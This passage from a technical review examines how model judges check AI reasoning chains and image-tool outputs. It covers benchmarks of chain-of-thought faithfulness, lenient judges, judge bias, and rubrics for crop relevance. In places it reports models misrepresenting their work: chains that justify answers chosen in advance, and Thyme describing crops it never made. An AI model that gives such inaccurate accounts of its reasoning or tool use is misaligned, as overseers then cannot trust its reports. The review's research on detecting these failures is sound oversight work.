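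The extent to which the judges overrate the solutions is less certain, because no human scored them. A scorer with a list of the deleted steps may penalise a gap that any reader could fill, such as a line of routine algebra. When 10 percent of the steps are deleted, a 13-step solution loses only one, so a rating near 4 may often be fair. Mittal and Arike doubt that GPT-4.1 gained much from being both the scorer and one of the judges being tested, since o4-mini's ratings were closer to the reference on average. But GPT-4.1 could still have had an advantage that was too small to put it first.

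No judge's average rating fell by even one point as the share of the chain of thought removed rose from 10 to 70 percent. This is the strongest evidence that the judges are lenient, and it doesn't depend on the reference.

A conventional grading program can also fail to detect a missing step. Ghafouri deleted a required laboratory check from 38 agent runs without changing the final answers, and the benchmark's original grader accepted all 38.

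### Limits of the planted errors

A model wrote the 450 errors in C2-Faith, and Mittal and Arike report no manual check that each rewritten step is wrong. They offer indirect evidence, such as the fact that all three judges caught 79.8 percent of the errors. Some of the remaining steps could be valid, in which case the judges were right to pass them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of human readers, has only 42 damaged chains, but each was verified by hand.

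C2-Faith also lacks rewrites that change the wording but keep the logic intact, so a judge could get some of its score by noticing that one step is worded differently from the steps around it. Ghafouri guarded against this with 60 harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal.

Planted mistakes are also artificial because the solution continues without reflecting them, whereas a real mistake often affects later steps. A planted mistake may therefore conflict with the next line, which gives a judge that sees the whole chain an extra clue.

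The results may not carry over well to chains of thought written mostly in words, as many in hint tests are. The errors that o4-mini caught were much denser in mathematical symbols than those it missed, which were more often in steps written mainly in words.

The most important limit of C2-Faith is that even a perfect score would show only that a judge can find flaws in an argument's logic, not that it can find a hidden cause of the answer. No model reached its answer through the benchmark's damaged solutions, so they contain no hidden cause to find.

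### Newer judges and real mistakes

In August 2026, Wang, Singh and colleagues tested newer judges on *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of solutions that leading models wrote to recent, open-ended mathematics problems. Human annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the wrong steps. The 200 solutions have about nine steps each, about four of them wrong. These mistakes are real and much more common than those in C2-Faith.

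The main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of sound steps that the judge accepts. The false alarm rates below follow from the detection rates and balanced accuracies that Wang, Singh and colleagues report.

| Judge | Balanced F1 | Errors detected | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 82.8% | 15.0% | 67.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 62.5% | 10.1% | 52.4 |
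| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 | 59.4% | 11.0% | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | 56.5% | 9.7% | 46.8 |

The judges' main weakness here is missing errors. Three of the four overlook more than a third of the wrong steps, while their false alarm rates are close to o4-mini's on single steps in C2-Faith. The two tests have no judge in common, and a subtle mistake in an olympiad proof is probably harder to spot than a flipped sign, so these results don't show that judges have got worse since 2025.

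Many of the misses seem to be due to chance. A single run of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored between 67 and 69, but three runs that discussed their findings reached 82.3. Pooling every step that any run flags gives most of this gain. A majority vote does worse because separate runs rarely flag exactly the same step.

Scores were lower on DeltaBench, which has long reasoning traces from science, coding and general reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4, and the panel of three runs scored 61.5. These traces are more like the long chains of current reasoning models than a 13-step solution is, so the DeltaBench scores are probably the better guide to how judges perform on those chains.

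### Human labels of faithfulness

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, had people label faithfulness itself. The dataset contains 1,183 real chains that four models wrote for questions on logic, general knowledge, mathematics and biology. Two annotators labelled 389 of the chains unfaithful, either because the reasoning seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance or because it had gaps and contradictions. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

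These labels differ from correctness. Annotators labelled 185 of the 790 chains with a right answer as unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with a wrong answer as faithful. A chain can contain a mistake and still accurately show how the model went wrong. So a judge that looked for errors step by step matched the annotators less well than one that assessed the whole chain for faithfulness, in 14 of 16 combinations of model and question set. On the logic and mathematics questions, the whole-chain judge agreed with the annotators at a kappa of 0.30 to 0.67.

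Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models can write more deceptive chains, which are harder to judge. The whole-chain judge's F1, the harmonic mean of its detection rate and the share of its flags that are right, averaged about 74 on chains from Llama 3.1 8B and 47 on chains from Gemini 2.5 Flash. But F1 also tends to fall when unfaithful chains are rarer. Random guessing scored about 40 on the Llama chains and 23 on the Gemini chains, so rarity may explain much of the drop. The judge's agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, was less consistently lower for stronger models. On the logic questions, it was highest for GPT-4o mini, one of the two stronger models.

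The annotators reached high agreement (kappa of 0.81 to 0.97) only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they could not settle. The explanation for one label is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", which the text alone can't establish. Since the judge's prompt describes much the same signs that the annotators used, agreement between the judge and the annotators mostly shows that a model can apply the annotators' criteria.

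The benchmark's intervention tests, one of which inserted mistakes into the chains, usually matched the human labels less well than the judges did. Shen and colleagues count this against the tests, but it could equally count against the labels, which don't measure whether an answer depended on its chain. The tests aren't a secure reference either, because the altered step may have been unimportant even if the chain as a whole mattered.

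### Can a judge's own reasons be trusted?

A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In the whole-chain task of C2-Faith, the judge flagged the solution but pointed to the wrong step in about a quarter to a third of the damaged solutions. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied this problem directly in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, though with document summaries instead of chains of thought.

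Five open-weight judges of seven to nine billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs of near-equivalent summaries. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction program. Without labels, Gemma-2-9B preferred the first candidate in 540 pairs. With labels, it preferred that candidate in all 1,000, although the texts were the same.

The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but it is less clear that the judge treated them as true. When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, Gemma still chose the first candidate 800 times, whereas a judge that favoured one label would have switched to the second candidate. The judges' explanations also changed in cases where the verdict did not, so they are poor evidence of what decided the verdict, at least for small judges like these.

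As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues had the judge first write notes with quotations from the texts, then score the summaries from those notes without changing them. Under the ordinary prompt, judges that had seen swapped labels changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts when they were shown the true labels, compared with 5 to 22 percent when they used the unchanged notes.

The notes also made the judges call most pairs a tie. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so the judges were usually right. Because the pairs contain almost no real differences, the experiment measures false alarms, not whether judges can find real errors. A judge that always answered "tie" would be perfectly stable in this experiment but would miss every planted error in C2-Faith.

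## How does a judge check what an image tool returned?

Checking an image crop should be one of the easier jobs for a model judge, because the judge can look at whether the crop contains the relevant object, such as a flag, whereas it often has nothing to compare a reasoning step with. Published rates still vary widely, partly because research teams ask the judge different questions and partly because they divide by different totals.

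### The CodeV protocol

Hou and colleagues published their crop check in November 2025 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. To pass, a crop must clearly show "any objects/content mentioned or implied in the question", and a run counts as faithful if at least one of its crops passes.

Hou and colleagues judge the crop and ignore the text around it because the content of a crop is easier to verify. In one run they print, for example, the model has to say whether a mailbox is to the left or right of a woman. It writes that it will crop the region around both, and its code contains four plausible coordinates, but the returned crop shows the woman's face and a wall. A judge that read only the reasoning and the code would have no reason to object, since the coordinates mean little without the photograph.

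The check also suits these models. Their developers trained them to find a small target in a large photograph by cropping, so a crop without the target usually means the search failed.

The table gives the share of all test questions on which each model was both correct and faithful. All four models have seven billion parameters.

| Model | V*: correct | V*: correct and faithful | HR-Bench 4K: correct and faithful | HR-Bench 8K: correct and faithful |
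|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 24.7% | 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 20.1% | 7.6% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 33.5% | 13.3% |

V* has 191 questions, so the margin of error on CodeV's 68.0 percent is about 7 points either way. CodeV's lead over DeepEyes is therefore too large to be due to chance.

On HR-Bench 8K, CodeV's accuracy falls only to 71.3 percent, but its faithful share drops to 13.3 percent. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of locating tiny regions in larger and busier images. The judge may also be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues, whose relevance check is stricter as written, passed 24.5 percent of DeepEyes's runs on the same benchmark, and human raters passed 22.7 percent of a sample. Those figures include runs with wrong answers, but a crop seldom supports a wrong answer, so including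 them can't explain much of the gap to the 6.7 percent DeepEyes got under the CodeV prompt. Either GPT-4o rejects many sound crops at this resolution under that prompt, or the two teams ran DeepEyes differently. The 13.3 percent is decent evidence that CodeV's crops get worse on larger images, but a poor estimate of how many are good.

Thyme's low figures have a different cause. When Hou and colleagues inspected its runs by hand, fewer than 10 percent called a visual tool. Thyme often wrote about a "cropped image" that it had never made. On V*, 7.0 percent of all runs passed, so if the same rate of tool use holds there, at least 70 percent of the runs with a crop must have passed. The score therefore reflects how rarely Thyme cropped much more than where it cropped.

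*FaithEyes* reports an average of 1.0 tool calls per V* question for Thyme, which casts doubt on whether the model's tool calls are rare. The two teams probably prompted the model differently or counted calls differently, so the 7.0 percent may not be a stable property of the model.

### Which runs belong in the denominator?

CodeV was correct and faithful on 68.0 percent of all V* questions. It answered 84.8 percent of them correctly, so as a share of its correct answers the figure is

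$$\frac{68.0}{84.8} = 80.2\%$$

Hou and colleagues use both denominators. Their table divides by all questions, but their text gives 57 percent for DeepEyes and 43 percent for Pixel-Reasoner as shares of correct answers. (They sometimes describe these as shares of tool calls, but the procedure counts questions, however many calls each one took.)

*FaithEyes* uses a third denominator, the number of correct runs that contain at least one tool image. CodeV called a tool and answered correctly on 79.1 percent of V* questions, so its figure becomes 86 percent. The last column below uses this denominator, based on the tool-use rates that Liu and colleagues measured for DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, and on the hand inspection for Thyme.

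| Model on V* | Of all questions | Of correct answers | Of correct answers with a crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| DeepEyes | 50% | 59% | about 59% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 34% | 43% | about 44% |
| Thyme | 7% | 8% | at least 70% |

Dividing by all questions mixes accuracy, willingness to crop and skill at cropping. A model that learned to answer more questions correctly would probably score higher even if its crops were no better. Dividing by correct answers removes the effect of accuracy, but still penalises a model for answering an easy question without a crop, which may be the right choice. CodeV answered 5.8 percent of V* questions this way. Dividing by correct runs with a crop avoids that penalty, but a model could then raise its score by cropping only when the target is easy to find.

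The FaithEyes model judges its own crops and discards those it finds unhelpful, so a run whose only crop was discarded would drop out of the denominator too. *FaithEyes* therefore also gives rates with the discarded crops put back: 86.7 percent on V*, 76.2 percent on HR-Bench 4K and 53.1 percent on HR-Bench 8K.

With the same denominator, the lead over CodeV is less than one point, rather than the 19 points between that 86.7 percent and CodeV's published 68.0. Even this comparison is rough, because the two teams used different judges and prompts. Dividing by all questions shows how often a user gets a correct answer with a relevant crop. Dividing by only the runs with a crop is better for measuring how well the model aims its crops. If a study also reports accuracy and the rate of tool use, readers can convert between the two figures.

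### Relevance and sufficiency

Liu and colleagues published their relevance and sufficiency checks in October 2025, also using GPT-4o as the judge. The judge receives all the crops from a run at once, with their coordinates in the original photograph, but not the photograph itself.

To check relevance, the judge must break the model's answer into claims and return "Yes" only if the crops support every claim. The crops are sufficient if the judge can reach the correct answer from them alone, and it is instructed to write "I don't know" if it can't. The judge, GPT-4o, makes each judgment five times, and the majority verdict is used.

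Both checks leave out runs without a crop but include runs with a wrong answer, which makes a fourth denominator.

### What each check lets through

In the harbour example, runs A and B pass all three checks, and runs C and D should fail them. With other crops, a run can pass some checks and fail others. In every row below, the model correctly answers "green".

| What the crops show | Crop check | Relevance | Sufficiency |
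|---|---|---|---|
| The flag on the smallest boat (A, B) | pass | pass | pass |
| Empty quay (C, D) | fail | fail | fail, unless the judge guesses |
| The smallest boat's hull, without the flag | pass | fail | fail, unless the judge guesses |
| A larger boat with a red flag | pass | fail | fail |
| A larger boat with a green flag | pass | pass | pass |
| Empty quay, then the right flag | pass | pass | pass |

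The hull passes the crop check because the question mentions a boat. The larger boats pass for the same reason, and the judge can't tell that they are the wrong ones because it never sees the rest of the harbour. The relevance and sufficiency checks catch the red flag but not the green one. The judge would need the whole photograph to catch both.

The "any objects" wording matters most for questions about two objects, which make up 76 of the 191 in V*. A crop that shows the woman but not the mailbox satisfies it, although nobody could answer the question from that crop. Hou and colleagues deliberately made the check similarly lenient when they used it for training, so that a model would get credit for isolating one of several targets.

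Yet Hou and colleagues present the mailbox run as an example of unfaithful tool use. Its first crop should pass under the prompt's wording, since it clearly shows the woman. The model then made a second crop, which it described as showing both the woman and the mailbox. Their other unfaithful example is similar. The question is where a person stands in relation to a recycling bin, and the last crop covers 73 percent of the photograph. They do not explain either label. GPT-4o may apply the prompt more strictly than its wording requires, in which case it passes fewer bad crops than the table suggests.

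The any-crop rule helps models that crop repeatedly. CodeV called its tool more than once on 27 percent of V* questions and 60 percent of HR-Bench 8K questions, while DeepEyes makes about one crop per question. If DeepEyes had cropped as often as CodeV, with each crop independently succeeding at DeepEyes's current rate, its faithful share of correct answers would have risen from 59 to about 61 percent on V* and from 10 to about 15 percent on HR-Bench 8K. CodeV's shares are 80 and 19 percent. Extra attempts could explain little of CodeV's lead on V*, but more than half of it on HR-Bench 8K. Trying again after a miss is sensible, but the check gives it the same score as finding the target on the first try.

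None of the three checks covers whether the crop was needed, as the annotation prompt in *$R^2$* does.

### Why are more crops sufficient than relevant?

Liu and colleagues tested DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and their own model, SCCM, which they trained to make small crops that still show enough to answer the question. They also labelled all the V* runs by hand.

| Model on V* | Relevant: GPT-4o | Relevant: people | Sufficient: GPT-4o | Sufficient: people |
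|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 56.5% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 26.2% | 37.2% | 41.0% | 43.7% |
| SCCM | 61.3% | 69.6% | 75.9% | 71.7% |

(The percentages for DeepEyes only fit a total of 170 runs, although it reportedly cropped on all 191 questions. Depending on how the other 21 runs would have scored, its relevance according to GPT-4o could be anywhere from 44.5 to 55.5 percent.)

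DeepEyes's relevance of 50.0 percent and the 49.7 percent from the CodeV protocol measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. The 50.0 percent counts runs whose crops support the whole answer, whether or not it is right. The 49.7 percent counts correct runs with a crop that shows any object from the question.

GPT-4o judges more crops to be sufficient than relevant. This seems odd at first, since a crop that reveals the right answer should also support a model that gives that answer. The reason could be that the model sometimes gives a different answer, such as "red" when its crop shows the green flag, or that the judge is guessing.

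Counts recovered from the published percentages show that, across the 544 labelled runs, GPT-4o judged 321 sufficient and 250 relevant, a difference of 71. People judged 313 sufficient and 292 relevant, a difference of 21, so most of GPT-4o's gap comes from the judge's errors. Most of those errors are in the relevance check, where GPT-4o rejected 48 of the 292 runs that people accepted, a false alarm rate of 16 percent, and accepted 6 of the 252 that people rejected.

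The relevance prompt is probably too strict. It requires the judge to reject an answer if any claim in it lacks support. When Liu and colleagues reworded the prompt without changing what it was meant to test, GPT-4o passed 304 runs instead of 250, slightly more than people did.

GPT-4o does sometimes guess, but almost only on position questions, which have two options in V*. It found 29 runs sufficient that people did not, and 27 of these were position questions. People labelled 157 position runs insufficient, so GPT-4o wrongly passed 17 percent of them. If the 27 were lucky coin flips, it guessed in about a third of the 157 runs, despite the instruction to write "I don't know". The coordinates may also have helped, since an object at the far right of a photograph is more likely to be right of another object than left of it. On attribute questions, GPT-4o instead rejected 16 runs that people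 found sufficient. The two kinds of error largely cancel, which is why its overall sufficiency rates look accurate.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer judge released by Google in 2026, seems to guess less than GPT-4o. It rated 60 of the 215 position runs sufficient, compared with 58 for people and 80 for GPT-4o. The totals for Gemini and people are similar, but they may cover different runs. Gemini's relevance verdicts were no better on Pixel-Reasoner, where it passed 25.1 percent and people passed 37.2 percent.

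Sufficiency scores also depend on how well the judge reads images. In one training variant, Liu and colleagues' model learned to return the whole photograph as its crop, usually twice. The whole photograph contains everything needed to answer, yet GPT-4o judged it sufficient on only 58.1 percent of V* questions and relevant on 25.7 percent. GPT-4o's own accuracy on V* is 64.4 percent, so the sufficiency score could hardly have been much higher. A failed sufficiency check may mean either that the evidence is missing or that the judge can't make it out.

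### Agreement with human raters

On V*, Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the human labels was 0.80 for relevance and 0.81 for sufficiency. On samples from HR-Bench, it was 0.71 and 0.77 at 4K, and 0.70 and 0.73 at 8K. Agreement was lower for questions about several objects. For sufficiency on V*, kappa was 0.85 on attribute questions and 0.66 on position questions.

These are good values for a model judge, and far above the 0.06 between two of Young's classifiers on the professor hint. But a kappa of 0.70 still allows large errors in the measured rates. On the HR-Bench 8K sample, people rated SCCM's crops relevant in 47.5 percent of runs, while the judge, GPT-4o, rated them relevant in 30.9 percent. For Pixel-Reasoner, the rates were 30.2 and 22.5 percent. Using the judge instead of people thus cut SCCM's lead from 17 points to 8. Because the judge doesn't lower every model's score equally,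 shifting the scores by a constant would not correct them.

Liu and colleagues advise caution about both the scores and the gaps between them, and rely mainly on the ranking. That is reasonable for first place, because SCCM ranks first on both checks, whether people or GPT-4o do the judging, on V* and both HR-Bench samples. It also came first on V* with Gemini as the judge, at two other temperature settings, and with the reworded prompts. The human labels come from the team that built SCCM, which is a weakness, though GPT-4o's verdicts also put it first.

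### Checking crops against drawn boxes

V* comes with human-drawn boxes around the targets, so a program can check its crops without any judge. Zhao and colleagues treat a crop as containing the target if it covers at least 90 percent of the box, and as missing it if it covers at most 10 percent. They used this to study how models read their own first crops, and do not highlight how often those crops hit the target, but their results imply it. If $s$ is the share of crops that contain the target, then the share of crops a model describes correctly is

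$$a = s\,(1 - m) + (1 - s)(1 - c)$$

where $m$ is how often the model misses a target that is there and $c$ is how often it claims to see one that is not. For DeepEyes, $a$ is 0.739, $m$ is 0 and $c$ is 0.941, so $s$ is about 0.72. The same calculation gives 0.52 for Pixel-Reasoner and 0.79 for CodeV.

The models rank in the same order as under the CodeV protocol, but the gaps between them differ. DeepEyes trails CodeV by about 7 points on the box figures, compared with 27 points when GPT-4o judges the correct runs with a crop. The box figures count only the first crop, so CodeV gets no credit for later ones, and they include runs with wrong answers. They may also leave out crops that contain only part of the target. Even so, the judge seems to have overstated how much worse DeepEyes aims.

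Boxes also make it possible to measure separately how much of the target the crop covers and how much of the crop the target fills. A yes-or-no verdict combines the two. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures both. Models in the Qwen3-VL series tend to make large crops that contain the whole target and much else, and one of them, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, still reasons well from such crops. DeepEyes crops more tightly without any gain in accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore bases its score on coverage and warns against training models to crop as tightly as possible.

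The size of DeepEyes's crops also helps explain its poor results on position questions. Liu and colleagues report that its crops cover an average of 0.7 percent of the photograph in V*, compared with 4.3 percent for SCCM. A crop that small seldom holds two separate objects, and people found only 9 percent of DeepEyes's position runs relevant, compared with 83 percent of its attribute runs. HR-Bench has no such boxes, so a program can't determine how much the judge's errors contribute to the very low rates there.

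## Which image operations can a judge verify, and which can it not?

Cropping only selects part of a photograph, so if a crop shows a green flag, the photograph contains one, although the flag may not be on the boat the question asks about. Most other tools alter the picture or return something other than a picture, so a judge that sees only the question and the output may approve a wrong result.

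Models use many image tools. *VTC-Bench* (2026) tests them on chains of operations from OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, with about five tool calls per question. The table groups common operations by what a judge needs to check them.

| Operation | What the check needs | Example | Error that the output alone can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | the question | colour of a boat's flag | the flag is on a similar boat |
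| Rotation or flip | the original image | is the boat left of the lighthouse? | a mirror image swaps left and right |
| Contrast change | the original image | price on a faded receipt | a faint decimal point vanishes, so 1.50 becomes 150 |
| Drawn mark | the original image | number of points on a chart | the mark covers a point |
| Segmentation | the original image | number of boats in a harbour | the tool left one boat out |
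| Count, measurement or calculation | the code and its inputs | total area of steel bars | the code uses a diameter as a radius |
| Depth estimate | measured distances | which of two chairs is nearer? | the tool mistakes a mirror for an opening |

These categories apply to operations rather than tool calls, since one call may crop an image, rotate it and raise its contrast. A call that combines operations needs the checks for each of them.

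### Operations that change the picture

Whether a judge needs the original image depends partly on the subject. If a model rotates a scanned page, upright text shows that the result is right. An aerial photograph of a harbour has no obvious upright position, and a mirrored one looks as natural as the original. The code would show whether the model called a flip function, but Hou and colleagues do not show their judge the code.

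Contrast changes are riskier because they can destroy evidence while making the image look better. The receipt that lost its faint decimal point in the contrast change is clean and legible, so a judge asked whether the price is clearly visible would answer yes. Showing the judge the original image helps only if the judge can detect the decimal point there.

A judge can often spot a badly misplaced line from the output alone, because drawing a mark leaves most of the picture in place. The judge needs the original to see what the mark covers, or to tell a line the tool drew from one already in the chart. Segmentation separates chosen objects from the rest of the picture, so an object the tool misses may not appear in the output at all. If the tool returns eleven boats on a black background, the judge can't tell from that image that the harbour held twelve.

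### Numbers and depth

Guo, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Seeing*, introduced VisualToolBench, a set of 1,204 tasks that require models to process images and often to calculate as well. One question in the dataset, which Scale AI publishes, is about a reinforced concrete beam. The model has to count the steel bars and work out their total cross-sectional area, which for $n$ bars of diameter $d$ is

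$$A = \frac{n \pi d^2}{4}$$

A judge that sees only the resulting number can verify little about it. Rerunning the code shows whether the model reported the number that the code produced, but not whether the formula or the inputs are right. If the code treats the diameter as a radius, the area comes out four times too large on every run. Someone has to read the code or calculate the area independently to catch that error, and catching a miscounted bar requires looking at the image again.

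Another VisualToolBench task shows why the inputs matter. It asks for the price of a gluten-free pizza from a photographed menu. The right answer is 16 dollars, 13 for the pizza and 3 for the crust. Gemini 2.5 Pro misread the pizza price as 14 and answered 17. Its addition was correct, so rerunning the calculation would have produced the same wrong total. Guo and colleagues attribute 72 to 82 percent of the failures of three models to visual perception and only 2 to 6 percent to calculation, which is the easiest step to rerun.

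Depth estimation adds a source of error that cropping lacks. A cropping program returns exactly the requested region, whereas a depth estimator is itself a trained model and can be wrong even when the request was sensible. *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools* (2025) includes tests in which a model must estimate relative depth. A person can often tell from the photograph which of two objects is nearer, and perhaps a judge can too. Neither can tell by eye whether a wall is 4.0 or 4.6 metres away, so checking that estimate requires a measured distance.

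### What a program can settle without a judge

A program can check several facts in a run's log and give the same answer every time. The simplest is whether a tool ran at all. This check would expose a model that describes a crop it never made.

Whether a tool ran is a poor measure of whether it helped. Guo and colleagues count a call as successful unless it returns an error message. On single-turn tasks, 95 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's calls succeeded, but the model passed 4 to 10 percent of the tasks, depending on the subject. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had a lower call success rate, 87 percent, but passed more of them, 23 to 29 percent.

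A program can also check coordinates. The zoom tool in *ARM-Thinker*, a system in which the judge can call tools, requires four numbers between 0 and 1,000, with the left edge before the right and the top above the bottom. If the resulting crop would be less than 28 pixels wide or high, the tool enlarges the box. The programs that run the code in CodeV and *FaithEyes* move out-of-range coordinates back inside the image. These repairs prevent needless crashes, but they turn some bad requests into successful calls. A log should therefore record both the box the model requested and the box the tool used.

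A judge can easily identify an exact repeat of the previous crop by comparing the two boxes, but identifying a near repeat requires a threshold. A slightly tighter second crop may be worthwhile if the first was hard to read. Hou and colleagues penalise repeated crops that change nothing, along with invalid coordinates and avoidable code errors.

Crops that cover nearly the whole image are just as easy to detect. *Mags-RL* (2026) tells its model that each box must cover less than 40 percent of the image, which a program could enforce. This limit would reject the last crop in CodeV's recycling-bin run, which covers 73 percent, and accept the second mailbox crop, which covers 21 percent. But it would also reject a sensible crop when a question concerns two objects at opposite ends of a photograph, so a large size is better treated as a warning than as proof of a bad crop.

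### Overlap with annotated boxes

None of these checks shows whether the crop contains the right object. To check that, a program needs human-drawn boxes like those in V*, which let it distinguish the smallest boat from a larger one. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes CodeVision, a system that rewards a model when its crops overlap more with the target region.

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to several tools. They score a zoom by comparing its box with the annotated one:

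$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 0.1\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the area of the target inside the crop, $FP$ is the area of the crop outside the target, and $FN$ is the area of the target that the crop misses. The weight of 0.1 reduces the penalty for extra background. A crop that contains the whole target but is ten times its size scores 0.69, about the same as the 0.67 for a crop that shows half the target and nothing else. With equal weights, the larger crop would score 0.18.

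This leniency suits a tool for looking closely, but it means the score penalizes overly large crops heavily only when the target is small. By the same formula, a "crop" of the entire photograph scores 0.17 if the target fills 1 percent of it and 0.83 if the target fills 20 percent.

For rotations and flips, the score is 1 if the image ends up in the correct orientation and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues know the correct orientation because they turned ordinary documents at random. This check is exact and needs no human annotation.

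For drawn lines and points, the score falls steadily with distance from the correct position. A vertical line loses all credit once it is a quarter of the image's width away. On a chart 800 pixels wide, with an axis that runs from 0 to 100 across that width, a line 20 pixels off gives a reading that is wrong by 2.5 but still scores 0.9. Extra marks also lower the score only slightly. A model that marks four points perfectly and adds a fifth scores 0.89, although its count is wrong. Dong and colleagues designed these scores to guide learning, which partial credit does well, but verifying a reading would require a much smaller tolerance.

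Half of the reward for tool use comes from the best call in the run, and the other half from the call that the model names in its answer. A model can therefore search freely, but it gets full credit only if it names a call whose image shows the target. The any-crop rule in CodeV's evaluation doesn't test whether the model can identify that image.

After training on these scores, the model went through a second stage that rewarded only its answers and their format. On rotated and flipped documents, it scored 77.3, compared with 62.6 for a model trained on answers alone. The approach works where the right operation is known. Dong and colleagues had suitable annotations for about 23,000 of their 27,000 training questions, partly because they generated 6,000 chart questions themselves. They left two existing chart datasets out of the first stage because those lacked annotations.

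Hou and colleagues considered box overlap for CodeV but chose a judge because boxes are expensive and many tasks have none. Even with more annotation, overlap would show only that the crop covers the place someone marked, not that the object is legible there. If the same price appears twice on a menu and the annotator marked only one, a good crop of the other scores zero.

### What the judge itself can't see

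A judge that looks at images can make the same perceptual mistakes as the model it judges. GPT-4o, the judge in the CodeV evaluation, answered 63.1 percent of HR-Bench questions correctly at 4K and 61.3 percent at 8K. At 4K, it scored 67.8 percent on questions about one object and 58.5 percent on questions about several objects. On VLMBlinds, a test of basic visual perception, it scored 45.1 percent.

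These scores probably understate how well GPT-4o judges crops, because the target in a good crop has already been found and enlarged. They are more relevant when the judge must find the target in the original image. GPT-4o is also an old model. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scores 74.6 percent on HR-Bench 8K without tools, but still gets about one question in four wrong.

Shrinking images makes the problem worse. During training, *FaithEyes* reduces each processed image to at most "1K" resolution, about 1,008 by 1,008 pixels, before passing it to the judge. Small crops are unaffected, but the 7,000-by-4,000-pixel crop from the recycling-bin run would shrink at least fivefold in each direction, so an object 50 pixels wide would become at most 10 pixels wide. The judge could then report that the object is absent even though the model being judged had received a more detailed image.

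Ambiguous questions cause a different kind of error. If a photograph shows five women with bags, a question about "the woman's bag" may be clear to its writer but not to the judge. Seeing the whole photograph would let the judge detect the ambiguity, but it would need an annotation to identify the woman the writer meant.

*ARM-Thinker* lets the judge zoom in before it decides. Its benchmark includes 550 items on fine visual detail. In many of them, the judge must choose between two or four confident responses. Only one is right, and each of the others contains a plausible mistake, such as the wrong colour for a cat. This tests the skill that crop judges need, although the judge compares written responses and does not inspect tool outputs. A judge that zooms may also crop the wrong region itself.

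### The two prompts in *FaithEyes*

*FaithEyes*, from July 2026, uses different judge prompts in training and evaluation, and the two judges miss different problems. The training judge sees only the question and the processed image, and must decide whether the image clearly shows what the question asks about. The evaluation judge is a much larger model that also sees the original image and accepts blur. It must first find the target in the original, then check that the processed image contains it and is reasonably focused on it.

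By their wording, the two prompts should treat some outputs quite differently:

| Output | Training judge | Evaluation judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tight but blurry crop of the right sign | may fail | pass |
| Nearly the whole photograph, target visible | pass | fail |
| Clear crop of a similar object elsewhere | pass | fail, if the judge finds the right object |
| Whole page, correctly turned upright | pass | may fail |

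Accepting blur is fair to the model, because a distant sign may be blurred in the original image and no crop can fix that. But a pass then shows only that the model looked in the right place, not that the sign was readable or that the model obtained the answer.

The last row shows a weakness in the evaluation prompt. The prompt describes only crops, and it tells the judge to reject a near-copy of the full frame "with no real zoom/crop". A correctly rotated page or a dark photograph that the model has brightened fits that description. The training prompt explicitly mentions rotation and contrast, but its judge can't check them because, unlike the evaluation judge, it can't compare the result with the original. The weakness in the evaluation prompt probably has little effect on the published rates for V* and HR-Bench, where models mostly crop, but it would matter if someone reused the prompt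 for scanned documents.

The training judge may also be stricter about loose crops than its prompt suggests. To prepare it, *FaithEyes* took example runs with two tool calls and labelled the first image unhelpful and the second helpful. Another model then wrote reasons for these labels, and had to cite imprecise cropping if the first image did contain the target. Because the labels reflect the order of the calls, some images labelled unhelpful may have been good enough to answer the question.

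Neither prompt covers calls that return only a number. The reward in *FaithEyes* subtracts failed calls and unhelpful images from the total, so under this formula a calculation that runs but prints a wrong number is not penalized.

### Grading the response with a written rubric

VisualToolBench avoids the need for a separate check for each tool by grading the model's response. The person who writes a task also writes a list of criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5, and a judge decides whether the response meets each one. The pizza task has five:

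| Criterion | Weight | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a one-topping pizza | 3 | met |
| Gives its price as $13 | 4 | not met |
| Adds $3 for the crust | 3 | met |
| Gives the total as $16 | 5 | not met |
| Explains the calculation | 2 | met |

The response earns 8 of 17 points, or 0.47. It fails the task because a pass requires meeting every criterion with a weight of 4 or 5. The rubric also shows that the model misread the menu and then calculated correctly, which a check of the final answer would not show.

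The main judge, o4-mini, agreed with human graders on 92 percent of the objective criteria and 74 percent of the subjective ones, or 88 percent overall. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement. If a task requires the model to meet two objective criteria, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will match the human graders on both only about 84 percent of the time.

The judge doesn't need to see the menu because a person has already recorded the correct facts. The same method works for web searches, calculators and weather records. But the judge reads only the response, so a model that read the price without cropping the image gets the same grade as one that cropped it. Reviewers discarded tasks that didn't seem to need image tools, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate was 2.7 points higher without any tools. So although a pass is good evidence that the model got the facts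 right, it is weak evidence that the model used its tools to get them.

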